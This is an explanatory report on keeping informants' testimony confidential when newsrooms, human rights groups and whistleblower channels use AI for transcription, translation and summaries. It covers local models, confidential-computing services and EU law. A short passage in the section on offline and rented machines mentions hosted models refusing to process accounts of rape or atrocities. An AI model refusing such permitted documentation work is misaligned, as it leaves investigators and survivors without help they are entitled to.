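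The argument is sound, but it supports only strong guarantees. At ε = 8 per record, the limit lets a 1% suspicion grow to 97%, and a witness with several records has even less protection. An organization that accepts such a budget is relying on today's attacks failing, just as it would with TRAP. It may still be right to do so, since the private models in Noor and colleagues' tests leaked far less than the limit allowed, but it shouldn't tell informants that the mathematical guarantee protects them.

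Fine-tuning a model on 300 transcripts with an ε near 1 for each person would probably leave it nearly useless, but a count of 40 witnesses remains useful at the same ε. The group could publish that count and honestly tell the stallholder that it will reveal almost nothing about whether she talked, however good the attacks become.

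## Running the model on the organization's own machines

An organization can also keep testimony away from AI companies by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a computer it controls. This on-premise deployment can produce a useful summary of one person's interview, a task that differential privacy doesn't work for, without sending the informant's words to a provider.

Small organizations already do this. The British civic group mySociety uses a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama to help flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its freedom of information site, according to mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025).

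### HURIDOCS and Uwazi

Human rights groups often hold testimonies, legal filings and investigation reports as PDF files, which ordinary software turns into scrambled text. HURIDOCS (2026) described an open-source tool that puts the text back in reading order and translates it. One model works out the page layout, and a language model then translates the text piece by piece. The language model runs in Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models.

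The layout model takes about a third of a second per page on a recent gaming graphics card. On an older desktop processor without a graphics card, it takes about 13.5 seconds per page, according to HURIDOCS's *PDF Document Layout Analysis*. At that speed, a thousand pages would take almost four hours, which is manageable overnight. Translation needs a more powerful machine.

The tool keeps documents on the group's server only if the group picks a model stored there. Ollama also offers models that run in the cloud, and the tool accepts them, so one wrong setting would send the testimony to a company.

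Uwazi, the database that HURIDOCS runs for human rights groups, keeps its data on HURIDOCS's servers and runs its models in HURIDOCS's own virtual machines, according to Booyzen and Piles González in *Uwazi's AI-powered Metadata Extractor*. This is on-premise deployment for HURIDOCS, but a group that rents a Uwazi database is using a nonprofit's hosted service. The group avoids AI companies but still has to trust HURIDOCS's security and its ability to resist a legal demand. Groups can host Uwazi themselves for free, but none of the standard price plans includes the machine learning features, according to HURIDOCS's *Uwazi refreshed*.

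Uwazi's extractor can save a lot of time. UPR Info, which tracks the recommendations countries make to each other at the UN, used to spend about three months processing 228 documents by hand. With the extractor, it processed 30,267 recommendations in two languages in 43 hours. In a pilot for SOS-Defenders, which documents arbitrary detentions, Uwazi translated 800 records from 23 countries into five languages, according to HURIDOCS's *Using machine learning in Uwazi to support human rights documentation work*.

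Those recommendations are public, and SOS-Defenders collects its records for people to browse. Confidential interviews are harder to process because they contain hesitations, dialect and details that nobody has edited. Uwazi also trains its extractors on each group's documents, so a group that trains one on testimony should guard the resulting model like any other fine-tuned model.

### Three small organizations with local models

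DARC develops OpenAleph, a search platform for investigative journalists. The platform transcribes audio and video with Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released with open weights. OpenAleph's developers tested the standard versions of Whisper, then switched to a faster one, which leaked memory until every second transcription crashed. Another version worked on a developer's machine but was very slow on the platform's Intel servers. The developers then connected a Mac mini to those servers, and OpenAleph now makes recordings searchable without sending them to an outside AI service.

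Sinar Project, a Malaysian civil society group with a team of four, built a more general server. Yusof and Nurliza (2026) report in *Tech Tarik* that it cost about 28,000 ringgit (roughly US$7,000). The team uses it for transcription, programming and questions about collections of documents in several languages. Its answers to these questions include citations so the team can check them.

Civio, an investigative newsroom in Madrid, bought a Mac Studio with 64 GB of memory to handle records of its 2,300 donors. According to de Vega's *Civio is building an AI agent for donor management*, the newsroom decided early on that donor data would never leave the office. Donors are not confidential sources, but their names and bank details raise a similar problem.

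| Organization | Task | Model | Hardware | Where data can still go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HURIDOCS (PDF tool) | Converting and translating documents | gpt-oss by default | A PC, ideally with a graphics card | A cloud model, if the user selects one |
| OpenAleph | Transcription | Whisper | Mac mini in a shared data center | DARC's servers, for clients elsewhere |
| Sinar Project | Transcription, document search, programming | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 | Custom-built workstation | Staff computers, over a private network |
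| Civio | Looking up donor records | Gemma 4 | Mac Studio, 64 GB | Slack, where staff read the answers |

The last row shows how easily a local system can leak. Civio's model runs in the office, but staff send it questions and receive answers through Slack, a hosted chat service. A donor's payment history can therefore end up on Slack's servers even though no AI company has processed it. A newsroom that copied this design for interview notes would put the ministry source's words in a log that a court could order Slack to hand over.

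Memory determines which models an organization can run. A model needs roughly

gigabytes of memory = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8,

plus some working space. Civio's model has 26 billion weights, which would fill 52 GB at 16 bits each but only 13 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it usually costs a little accuracy. Sinar Project runs a model with 35 billion weights at about 5 bits each, or roughly 22 GB. Some jobs need far less. Tech To The Rescue's *Local transcription and document processing for field operations* recommends document readers with about a quarter of a billion weights, which run without a graphics card.

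### Which copies disappear and which remain

If the investigator transcribes, translates and summarizes the stallholder's interview on the group's computer, the three companies that would have done this work never receive the interview, or the IP addresses and upload times that could show where and when the two women met. But the computer accumulates copies of the interview, some of which the investigator may not know about.

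| Local copy | Why it exists | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | Someone has to check the transcript against it | Move it to an encrypted drive, then delete it on schedule |
| Transcript and translations | HURIDOCS's tool writes one file per language, plus one with the text and position of every passage | Keep only the versions in use |
| Temporary files | Programs write them during conversion, and the computer may move working memory to disk | Encrypt the whole disk |
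| Search index | The model needs it to find passages | Build a separate index for each investigation |
| Logs and chat history | Software records errors, questions and users' activity | Turn off what nobody needs and shorten the rest |
| Backups | Disks fail | Encrypt them and apply the same deletion schedule |

Some of these copies also protect informants. Uwazi offers activity logs, which could reveal a colleague opening files without a reason. An intruder who read the same logs would learn which files the investigators opened most often.

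On-premise deployment protects people from outsiders, so it does little for the factory technician. If her employer runs the whistleblower channel's model on company servers, colleagues of the managers she accused administer the machines that store her complaint. A service hosted by an outside firm could be safer for her, as long as her employer can't access the account.

### Offline, connected and rented machines

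People use "local" for quite different arrangements. The safest is a computer that never connects to a network, so nobody can steal its files remotely. The investigator carries files to it on a USB drive. She also has to carry over the models and software updates, because tools like HURIDOCS's otherwise try to download a missing model automatically. Colleagues in other cities can't use the machine.

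Sinar Project and Civio chose connected machines, which staff reach through a virtual private network (an encrypted link to the office). This is much more convenient, but an attacker who takes over one staff laptop may be able to query the whole archive.

A third option is to run an open-weight model on a rented server. Journalists at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK have used both their own machines and leased ones, according to a conference session by Bøe and Bjørke (2026). *KI ser på porno* (2025), a report on NRK's use of AI to study violence in pornographic films, has a heading that translates as "Local models in the cloud". No AI company logs the prompts in this arrangement, and the customer decides which files to keep. But the hosting company owns the hardware, so it could copy the memory while the model is running, and a government could order it to hand over the disks. Encrypting the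 disks doesn't protect readable text while the server is processing it, a gap that confidential computing tries to close.

Running an open-weight model locally also gives people who document atrocities more alternatives to try when a hosted model refuses their material. Bøe and Bjørke advertised local models partly as a remedy for hosted ones that refuse to process sexual material, and an investigator with a survivor's account of rape could meet the same refusals.

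### How good local translation is

HURIDOCS compared local translation models with DeepL, a commercial hosted service. The first test used 8,000 sentences, translated from Arabic into English and from English into Spanish, French and Russian. The second used 1,691 paragraphs from human rights documents. HURIDOCS scored the translations by averaging several automatic measures, most of which estimate how closely a translation's meaning matches the original.

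| Model | Score on sentences | Time for 8,000 sentences | Score on human rights paragraphs | Time per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL (hosted) | 79.84 | 62 minutes | no result | no result |
| Seed-X 7B | 79.75 | 68 minutes | 82.57 | 1.9 seconds |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | 77.78 | 49 minutes | 79.03 | 1.4 seconds |
| Hunyuan-MT 7B | 77.76 | 52 minutes | 80.33 | 1.3 seconds |
| Aya 35B | 77.62 | 27 hours | 80.33 | 39.9 seconds |
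| gpt-oss | 75.72 | 10 hours | 79.93 | 7.8 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 | 71.34 | 48 minutes | no result | no result |

The best local model translated practically as well as DeepL, at about the same speed. It has only 7 billion weights, so it fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and it beat a model five times its size that took a day longer. A group that keeps HURIDOCS's default, gpt-oss, gets a slower and somewhat worse translation than it could.

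The scores are averages, so they could hide a rare but disastrous error, such as a dropped "not" in a sentence about who fired. DeepL is also only one hosted competitor, and a frontier model might do better. More seriously, HURIDOCS tested only languages with a great deal of text online, and the stallholder may speak one with very little.

Open-weight speech models now exist for such languages. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages. Meta reports that it gets fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78% of them, but in only 36% of those with less than ten hours of training recordings. Even one wrong character in ten can spoil a name in most sentences, and the translation model then translates the damaged text. Before relying on such a system, the group should have a native speaker record a few invented interviews and check the output. The group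 could also send these recordings to a hosted service without endangering anyone, and compare the results to see how much quality it loses by running the model locally.

How well search and summaries work depends more on the particular model. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small models as research assistants on standard newsroom hardware. The models generally followed a research plan and cited documents correctly, but how often they made things up varied greatly between models and between document collections. A correct citation at least lets the investigator check whether the cited passage supports the claim.

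Civio had a related problem when its head of technology let the model explore the donor database freely. The model returned wrong figures and was very slow to answer simple questions, so the team restricted it to approved routines, such as one that fetches a donor's payment history. This restriction is harder to apply to testimony because investigators rarely know the useful questions in advance. But a fixed routine could still handle a request like "find every interview that mentions the northern checkpoint", and the investigator would then read the interviews.

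### Invented passages in transcripts

Speech recognition can add sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran thousands of short recordings, many from people with aphasia, a language disorder, through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer.

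Whisper predicts likely text from the sound and from the words it has already written, so during a pause, when the sound provides little information, it may continue with plausible words that nobody said. A witness describing how two men died is likely to pause often. If one 30-second stretch in a hundred contained invented text, the transcript of her forty-minute interview would have about a 55% chance of containing some.

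Whisper still invents text when it runs locally. OpenAleph's developers tested every size of the model on their own machines, and none performed consistently well. When a recording of an old army appeal ended with a second of silence, the largest model added a sentence of gibberish about "sobriety intellectuals" and 38% of women. A faster version still made things up in nearly every other test. Gibberish is easy to notice, but an invented "he had a gun" would be harder to catch because it would fit the stallholder's account.

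OpenAleph at first used the transcripts only for search, so users could find a passage but not read the whole text. Its developers later decided to show full transcripts, labeled as AI-generated. The first approach is probably better for testimony, since it sends the investigator back to the recording before she quotes anything. She can also cut long silences before transcription or compare the output of two models, though neither removes every error.

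The group needs the recording to check the transcript, but the recording is also the copy that best identifies the stallholder. The group should therefore check the important passages quickly and then delete the recording, unless a court may later need it as evidence.

Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends offline tools such as Whisper for audio too sensitive to give to a third party, but adds that typing out the relevant parts by hand is sometimes easiest and safest. An hour of audio takes three or four hours to type. At that rate, typing all 300 of the group's forty-minute interviews would take 600 to 800 hours. The twenty about the shooting would take 40 to 53 hours, a little over a week's work for one person.

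### Costs and weak security

Delays and technical problems are often a bigger obstacle than the purchase price. Sinar Project collected twelve quotations and took ten months to get its server because prices kept rising and parts were unavailable. Its graphics card still serves only one or two people at a time. The software crashed because it misidentified a minor component as a second graphics card, and the team had to find a workaround. OpenAleph's developers disabled a graphics card while testing a language model and had to reinstall the card's internal software. Civio was still testing four months into its project.

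These organizations all had technical staff. A small human rights group may have nobody who can repair the server, and an investigator on deadline may paste the transcript into ChatGPT instead. For such a group, a small transcription program on one laptop is more realistic than a server. Freedom of the Press Foundation also points to transcription features built into some recent phones.

Small groups are also worse than large providers at keeping intruders out. A cloud company has staff who watch for attacks at night, while a small group may not install an update for months. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but users often change that setting so that colleagues can connect. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 Ollama servers reachable from the open internet. Most presumably held nothing as sensitive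 as testimony. A group that made the same mistake could let strangers use its model and might also expose any archive connected to it.

Whether the group's own machines are safer than a provider's depends on who is looking for the informant. A provider in another country may defend its servers better against criminals, but it may also have to obey that country's courts. A subpoena to the provider can't reach a badly maintained machine in the group's office, but an intelligence service could probably break into it.

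### When someone seizes the machine

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson while investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents. They took her iPhone, two laptops and other devices. According to court filings, the FBI could not extract data from the iPhone because she had turned on Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts how the phone communicates with other devices. But agents unlocked her work laptop by having her put a finger on its fingerprint reader.

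The *Post* went to court, and a magistrate judge temporarily stopped the government from examining the devices. In February he decided that the court, not a government team, would search them. He also criticized prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act when they applied for the warrant, the same omission as in the search of Tim Burke's accounts. Unlike a reporter whose provider receives a secret warrant, Natanson knew about the search at once and had a newspaper's lawyers to fight it. But by the time the judge intervened, the agents already had the devices, which held material from hundreds of sources unconnected to the contractor.

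Local AI can make the seizure of a group's computer worse. Before the group had AI tools, soldiers who took its hard drive would have found 300 recordings, some in languages they didn't speak, and would have needed weeks to listen to them. Now the same drive may hold transcripts, translations and an index of people and places. If the computer is unlocked, the soldiers can use the group's model to find out who was at the northern checkpoint.

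Full-disk encryption is the first defense. It works best when the computer is off, because a running machine keeps the key in memory. A server that runs around the clock is therefore more exposed than a laptop the investigator turns on for an hour and then shuts down completely. A long password is safer than a fingerprint, which someone can take by force in seconds. Neither helps if soldiers are willing to torture the investigator, so it is better if she can't unlock the archive alone.

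Deletion is more reliable because nobody can be forced to reveal what no longer exists. But modern solid-state drives may keep old data after a program has deleted or overwritten a file. The group should encrypt files from the start, so that destroying the key makes any remaining data unreadable. It also has to delete the backups and the passages in the index. As with prompts, it should set a schedule for deletion in advance.

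Split storage limits what any one seizure reveals. The group could keep coded transcripts in its office and the list matching codes to names with a partner abroad. It could also divide the key to the archive so that opening it takes two people in different countries. *Ulikhet for loven* (Bjørke, Fange and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler precautions that Norwegian journalists took with court verdicts. They kept the drive of verdicts locked in a cabinet, and removed names and encrypted the data before sharing them with a partner organization. Codes alone wouldn't hide the stallholder's identity, because her transcript still mentions the onion stall and her daughter's vaccination. Splitting the archive by investigation would at least keep soldiers who seize one laptop from getting every witness's transcript.

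A group can reasonably store an encrypted backup with an ordinary cloud company abroad, provided that only the group holds the key, because the company doesn't need to read the files to store them. A hosted model needs readable text to produce summaries, so the group can't reasonably trust the cloud with that work.

### Filtering text before a hosted model sees it

An organization that wants a hosted model's quality without sharing the full testimony can remove sensitive details on its own computer and send only the rest.

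The same Norwegian project did this in 2024 with about 9,000 criminal verdicts. NRK and its partner Lighthouse Reports wanted to know whether rich defendants got lighter sentences, so they needed to find the aggravating and mitigating circumstances in each case. They used GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud, under a contract that barred Microsoft from storing the data or training on it. This only partly reassured the journalists, so their software picked out the paragraphs containing variants of "aggravating" or "mitigating", removed names, birth dates and the dates of events, and sent those paragraphs one at a time. GPT-4 sorted the circumstances into 36 categories.

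The journalists judged the results good enough after comparing them with a manual review of 100 verdicts, though Lighthouse Reports' *Norway's criminal justice system is regularly hailed as a model* acknowledges that some classifications may be wrong. The design worked well because the question was narrow, and whether a defendant confessed does not depend on the defendant's name. A paragraph about an unusual crime could still identify someone, particularly because the verdicts were public documents.

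Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, automated the idea with a local language model:

1. The local model reads the user's request and writes a new one that leaves out private details.
2. The hosted model answers the new request.
3. The local model combines this answer with the original request to produce the final text.

The researchers collected 901 real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, mostly about job applications, finances and emails. In the best setup, a Llama model with 8 billion weights filtered requests before they went to GPT-4o-mini. An AI judge rated the final answer at least as good as ChatGPT's original in 85.5% of cases, and 7.5% of the private details reached GPT-4o-mini.

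The quality figure is somewhat inflated. When the judge gave a different verdict after the order of the two answers was reversed, the researchers counted a tie, and ties passed. In a check on 50 pairs of answers, human raters agreed with about two thirds of the judge's decisions to pass the local model's answer.

The leakage figure would be worrying for testimony. Each request contained about three private details, so if leaks were independent, roughly one request in five would leak at least one. At the same rate, an interview with thirty such details would leak about two. The details in the requests were mostly the kind that a redaction program finds, such as names, employers and cities. A combination like the onion stall, the checkpoint and the vaccination might not count as a leak, although the tests on the Anthropic interviews showed that removing names often fails to hide the speaker.

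Newer local models would probably filter better than the 2024 one, but a hosted model would still need the sensitive details to summarize testimony. It can write a good cover letter without knowing the applicant's name, because the local model can fill the name in afterward. But if the filter removes the checkpoint, the soldiers and the date from the stallholder's account, little is left to summarize, and if it leaves them in, the provider has her testimony.

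The mixed design suits questions that arise from testimony but don't contain it. The investigator could ask a hosted model how market licenses usually work, or which injuries a certain rifle causes, and then use the local model to apply the answer to the interview. She should still avoid sending many such questions from one account on the same afternoon, since together they could reveal what the witness described.

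## Hosted models sealed in protected hardware

Removing every sensitive detail from testimony before a hosted model sees it leaves the model little to summarize. Some newer services accept the whole transcript and try to make it unreadable to the company that runs them. For journalists who want a chatbot with fewer privacy risks, Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests one of these services, Confer, founded by Moxie Marlinspike, who also created the encrypted messaging app Signal. Only users can read their Confer chats, according to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*.

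Under a zero-retention contract, the operator promises not to keep the text. Confer instead uses confidential computing, which is meant to stop the operator from reading it at all.

### How a protected chat works

The administrator of an ordinary server can read anything in its memory. Confidential computing sets aside part of the machine as a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who reads it sees only scrambled data. Large models run on graphics processors, which need similar protection.

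Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a chat system of this kind. If the investigator used it for the stallholder's transcript, it would work like this:

1. The investigator's computer and the enclave exchange temporary keys and derive a secret that only the two of them share.
2. The enclave proves that it is genuine, a step called remote attestation.
3. The computer encrypts the transcript with the shared secret and sends it.
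4. The enclave decrypts the transcript, the model writes the summary there, and the summary goes back encrypted.

The extra work hardly slows the answer once the model is reasonably large, with about 32 billion weights.

Attestation matters most because, without it, an operator could run an ordinary server and call it an enclave. When the enclave starts, the system calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software inside the enclave. Changing one line of code changes the fingerprint. The chip signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The investigator's computer checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the approved software, and sends nothing if they differ.

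According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?*, Confer's code is open source, so people with the right skills can check that the server runs the published version. Few investigators have those skills, so most will have to trust that someone else has checked.

A valid attestation doesn't prove that the software is safe. The security company Trail of Bits audited a similar system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. In two of the severe cases, the enclave loaded data that the measurement didn't cover, so someone inside Meta could have read messages while the check still passed. Through another flaw, an attacker who broke into an enclave just once could have impersonated it to users indefinitely. Before launch,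 Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits thinks the approach can work but expects other companies to make the same mistakes, so a group considering Confer should ask whether outsiders have audited it as thoroughly.

### Confer, Apple, Google and Meta

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. It originally ran only on Apple's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centers, where Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine in the system.

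Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for Gemini models, in which staff have no access to user data even in an emergency. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which applies its WhatsApp system to whole conversations with its chatbot.

| Service | Use | What outsiders can check | How it handles identity |
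|---|---|---|---|
| Confer | General chatbot | Open-source code and attestation | Users log in with a passkey, a key tied to their device |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | AI features on Apple devices | Apple publishes the server software | Apple requires that nobody can target a particular user |
| Google Private AI Compute | AI features on devices such as Pixel phones | An outside audit and published software fingerprints | Other companies' relays hide the IP address |
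| Meta Incognito Chat | Chatbot in WhatsApp and Meta's AI app | Two outside audits and a public log of approved software | A relay run by Fastly separates identity from content |

When Google launched its system in November 2025, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, although Google planned to let them. Users therefore had to trust Google more than Confer's design requires users to trust Confer.

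Apple's and Google's systems process requests from features built into their own devices, so they are less convenient for an organization with 300 transcripts to process. They may also cover only some of a phone's AI features. A Pixel's network log shows when a request goes to Private AI Compute, so a reporter could test a feature with harmless text and check the log before using it on a source's notes.

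### What the operator can see and a court can obtain

If the protection works, a warrant like the one Homeland Security served on OpenAI would not get readable prompts from Confer. Confer also couldn't search everyone's chats for a phrase from the technician's complaint. A legal hold could make it keep encrypted data, but it would have no readable text to keep.

Meta runs its safety classifiers inside the enclave. Christakis and Swire explain that the classifiers can make the chatbot refuse a request without showing Meta the text. The investigator might still get a refusal when she asks about a massacre, but no employee could read the flagged conversation, as they might under ordinary safety monitoring. However, a user who reports a bad answer to Meta sends it the exchange, so staff should never do this with testimony.

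The operator may still have the kind of metadata that other hosted tools collect. If a court ordered the operator to hand it over, the metadata could show that the investigator used Confer from the stallholder's district on the afternoon of the interview.

Relays like Google's and Meta's reduce this risk. The relay knows who is connecting but can't read the request, while the AI company receives the request without the user's identity. The separation ends if the two companies combine their records, and a court with authority over both could order each to hand over its records.

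The text also remains readable on the investigator's device. Confer encrypts conversations with a key kept on that device, so soldiers who force her to unlock her laptop may be able to open her chats. Passkeys can be stored in a browser, a password manager or the operating system, so the group needs to know where each investigator's passkey is stored.

A government could also try to make the operator change the app so that it copies the transcript before encrypting it. Server attestation wouldn't reveal this change because the enclave would still run the approved software, so someone would have to notice it in the app.

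### The 2025 attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest protections from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes and uses a small, cheap device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system. The researchers extracted attestation keys, then ran work outside the protected area of an Nvidia processor while still passing its attestation check.

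Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier and affected an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that software or firmware updates can't fix the flaw that Battering RAM exploits.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) gave the same reason for leaving its position unchanged. A service that advertises protection from its own operator is therefore using chips whose makers do not claim to protect against an operator with physical access.

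Soldiers at a checkpoint can't reach a server in another country. The data center's technicians could, as could anyone who bribes or threatens them, or a government that can compel the hosting company or intercept a machine on its way to the data center. Most burglars couldn't carry out an attack that requires control of the operating system, but the host already has that control. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, dkg argues that confidential computing is weakest against an adversary as powerful as the company that runs it.

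An attacker may not need access to the operator's machines. They could buy a server, extract its attestation keys, and use them to make a fake enclave look genuine, then try to direct users to it. Apple's hardware list should make this harder, since a machine that isn't on the list isn't part of the system. After Trail of Bits raised the issue, Meta limited which processors users' apps may trust.

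An enclave that stores nothing holds the informant's testimony only while the model processes it, so an attacker generally has to be in place before the investigator sends the transcript. Stealing a provider's logs, by contrast, exposes months of past testimony. If each session has its own temporary keys, breaking into the machine a year later shouldn't let an attacker decrypt traffic recorded today.

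Some later attacks needed no physical access. In 2026, researchers described Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD-protected machines and forge their attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded to research showing that a malicious host could infer data from Intel-protected machines by watching how programs use shared parts of the processor. Intel said developers can prevent this by carefully writing the software that runs inside the enclave. A group can't judge that for itself, but it can ask the service which chips it uses and how it has dealt with both attacks.

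### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone who can't break into the enclave may still learn something by watching the connection to it. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words in each piece but not its length or arrival time. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal what a user asked about.

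Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained software to pick out the money laundering questions. They kept a fifth of the versions out of the training to test whether the software recognized the topic in new wording.

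The score in the table combines the share of target conversations the software found with how often its flags were correct. A perfect score is 100%. The last column is a projection for a network with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic. It assumes the software is set to find a tenth of the target conversations.

| Model | Score of the best attack | Share of flagged conversations on the topic (projected) |
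|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 93.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% |

Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%, and all seventeen had a projected 100% in the last column. A single false alarm in the test would reduce that 100% to 2.3%. Judging from the lower numbers in the column, each test contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations, so one false alarm equals about four per 10,000. For every 10,000 unrelated conversations, the software would find an average of only 0.1 real target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

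They also list reasons why a real attacker might do better. More training data improved the attack, and they tested only single questions, not long conversations or several chats from one person. Earlier research went further in one respect by reconstructing plausible wording of answers from the lengths of their tokens.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random filler to each piece of the answer. On one model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical for now. Sending several tokens at a time and inserting fake pieces also helped, but neither stopped the attack completely. The published scores predate the fixes and don't cover current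 models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Confidential computing doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the answer still has to leave the enclave and cross the network. A relay may not help either, since the investigator's internet provider can watch the traffic between her and the relay. The group should ask whether a service disguises the size and timing of its answers.

### Why a topic can be enough

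The state that the stallholder fears may control the local internet companies. Suppose it learns that someone in her district has been asking a chatbot about shootings at checkpoints. Even without a name or the testimony, it can find out whose connection was used. If the connection belongs to the investigator, phone location records may then lead the state to the stallholder.

Repeated use makes detection more likely. If the software catches one relevant conversation in ten and the chances are independent, it has about an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty such conversations. Nobody has tested the attack on requests to summarize or translate long interviews, so the real chance could be much lower. False alarms are dangerous too, because a state may question whoever the software flags.

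The technician faces the same problem if she rewrites her complaint on the factory's Wi-Fi. Her employer runs that network and can probably see that she connected to a private chatbot shortly before the complaint arrived, even if it learns nothing about the topic. She would do better to rewrite it at home on her own device.

### When to choose a sealed service

A sealed service such as Confer is better than a contract when the main danger is the provider's log. It suits a freelancer who can't get zero retention, or a reporter whose government could serve a warrant on OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, it also leaves no readable log with the customer.

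A contract may still be the better choice when the group needs a particular model. According to Constantin, Marlinspike told an interviewer that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", although the large companies could build one. Freedom of the Press Foundation says Confer's free version uses a more limited model that may refuse questions China would censor. The free version could therefore be useless for documenting abuses by Chinese police, though paying users can choose other models.

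A local machine is safer if the adversary could compel the hosting company or watch the investigator's connection. An offline computer sends no traffic to analyze and doesn't depend on a remote chip to stop its owner from reading the data. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, likewise find AI features less concerning when they run entirely on the user's device.

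But a two-person group with an unpatched server or an office that soldiers regularly search may be safer sending one interview at a time to a well-audited sealed service abroad and keeping no copy of the chat. For the twenty interviews about the shooting, where the state is the adversary, the group should use an offline laptop if it has one that can do the work.

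## How newsrooms, human rights groups and whistleblower channels choose

A group's budget mostly determines whether it can spare an offline laptop. Whether it can legally send testimony anywhere else depends on what kind of organization it is and where it works.

### Which duties are binding

European law protects a journalist's source mainly by restraining the state. Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, bars EU governments from forcing journalists to identify their sources, and from searching newsrooms or installing spyware to identify them. Governments can make exceptions for an overriding public interest, normally with a judge's prior approval. The ban also protects people who might know a source's identity through a regular or professional relationship with the newsroom. This might include a transcription company, though the point is untested.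 The Act doesn't bind American courts, so it could not stop a New York judge from ordering OpenAI to produce a Berlin reporter's chats.

The Act also doesn't specify which tools editors should use. A newsroom's obligation comes from the reporter's promise, which some countries enforce by law. In Sweden, a journalist can commit a crime by revealing an anonymous source. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a man sue two newspapers that had printed his name after promising not to. Both rules were written for deliberate disclosure, and it is unclear how they would apply to a reporter who pasted a source's name into a chatbot.

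Whistleblower channels have the strictest rule. Under Article 16 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, only the authorized staff who handle reports may learn a whistleblower's identity, unless she explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. The rule also protects quasi-identifiers and any other information that could reveal her identity, directly or indirectly. National laws apply it to companies with 50 or more workers and must penalize breaches. If the factory technician worked in the EU, a compliance officer who pasted her complaint into a personal ChatGPT account would probably break this rule. An outside firm may run the channel, so a contract with an AI provider isn't automatically unlawful, but the company would have to explain why the provider counts as authorized.

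Article 18 of the same directive covers reports by phone. If a channel documents a recorded call with a transcript, the staff responsible for the report must prepare the transcript and let the whistleblower check, correct and sign it. The EU adopted this rule in 2019, before speech models inventing sentences became a concern, but it is a good remedy for that problem.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds organizations established in the EU and some outside it. Three of its articles matter most for testimony:

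- Article 9 prohibits processing data about ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health or sex life unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the need to pursue a legal claim. Accounts of persecution nearly always contain such data.
- Article 28 covers processors, companies that handle data on an organization's behalf. A processor needs a written contract, may act only on documented instructions, and must get permission before bringing in other companies. A provider that trains its own models on the text has gone beyond acting on instructions.
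- Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. If the organization can't bring that risk down, it has to consult the data protection authority before it starts.

EU countries must exempt journalism from parts of the GDPR where free expression requires it, so newsrooms often have more legal freedom in handling personal data than human rights groups do. A human rights group in an informant's own country may be subject only to local privacy law, even if the informant fears the government that wrote it.

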